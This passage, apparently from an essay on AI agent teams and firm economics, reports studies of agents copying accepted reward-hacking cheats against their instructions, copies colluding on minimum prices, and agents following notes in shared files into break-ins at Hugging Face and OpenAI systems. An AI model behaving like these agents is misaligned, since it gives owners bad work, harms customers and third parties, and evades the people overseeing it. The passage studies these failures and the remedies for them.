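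Changing the instructions helped a great deal. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one copy responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any part of it. Neither a group chat nor reviews by other copies worked reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues did not have to retrain the model, which suggests that much of the trouble came from how the work was divided among the copies.

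Discussion can also change a group's judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three agents discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds. The groups were more utilitarian than single models, giving more weight to the greatest overall good. An owner who has tested one copy alone may therefore not know what several copies will decide together.

A team can also pick up bad behaviour from one of its members. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass this test. In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had marked as accepted,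 compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In their written reasoning, the agents often gave the acceptance of an earlier cheat as a reason to copy it. This suggests they were mistaken about what the owner would allow. Marking the acceptance as reversed after an audit cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, but most agents still cheated despite the rule in their instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating is not inevitable in such teams.

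The experiments also support the idea that goals can drift within a context. After seeing a cheat accepted on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the next, even though they could not see any teammate's work, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had not involved an accepted cheat. When fresh copies took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, so starting a new context removed most of the effect.

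Some agents tried to stop the cheating. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, only 20 per cent copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent still copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid also cites a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which members of a research swarm reported a cheat to the others but had no tools to stop it spreading.

### Agreeing with one another and agreeing with the owner

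Copies can agree with one another without agreeing with their owner. If a hundred copies all decide that passing a faulty test matters more than following the rules, they can work together smoothly, and the owner gets bad code. Such a team may have low coordination costs but high agency costs.

Copies with different owners can also reach agreements that harm outsiders. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight copies, each supposed to maximise its own profit. When they could write to each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched prices by reading a public list. The sellers had separate interests but easily cooperated at their customers' expense, so giving copies separate owners may not be enough to make them compete.

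Sunehag describes a more extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. Agents with different assigned tasks followed the notes they found there, left their own tasks and joined collective projects, which led to break-ins at the AI company Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. Ignorance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the reports don't establish how much of the behaviour was due to competing goals and how much to poor reasoning.

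Sunehag recommends that agents leave agreements and priorities to their users, and check with them before making any commitment outside an approved task. This would use up some of the time that copying saves. If 10,000 copies each ask a person one question a day, and each answer takes two minutes, the company needs more than 300 hours of people's time a day. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misalignment could be correlated across instances, in which case many copies might fail to ask at once.

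The same gap can exist between a firm and its shareholders. Suppose all the copies that run a company put growth ahead of profit. They spend £10 million on a factory that adds £7 million to the company's value. Nobody inside the firm has to haggle with or monitor anyone, but the shareholders lose £3 million. Patel expects this problem to get worse, because the copies would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

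Close agreement among the copies could make such waste harder to discover. Suppose the shareholders question five managers, each of whom has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the waste. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, if the managers decide independently, but only 20 per cent if they are copies that all respond in the same way. As with the founder's office, investors who foresee the waste will pay less for the shares, so raising money to grow may still be expensive for a firm with almost no conflict among its workers.
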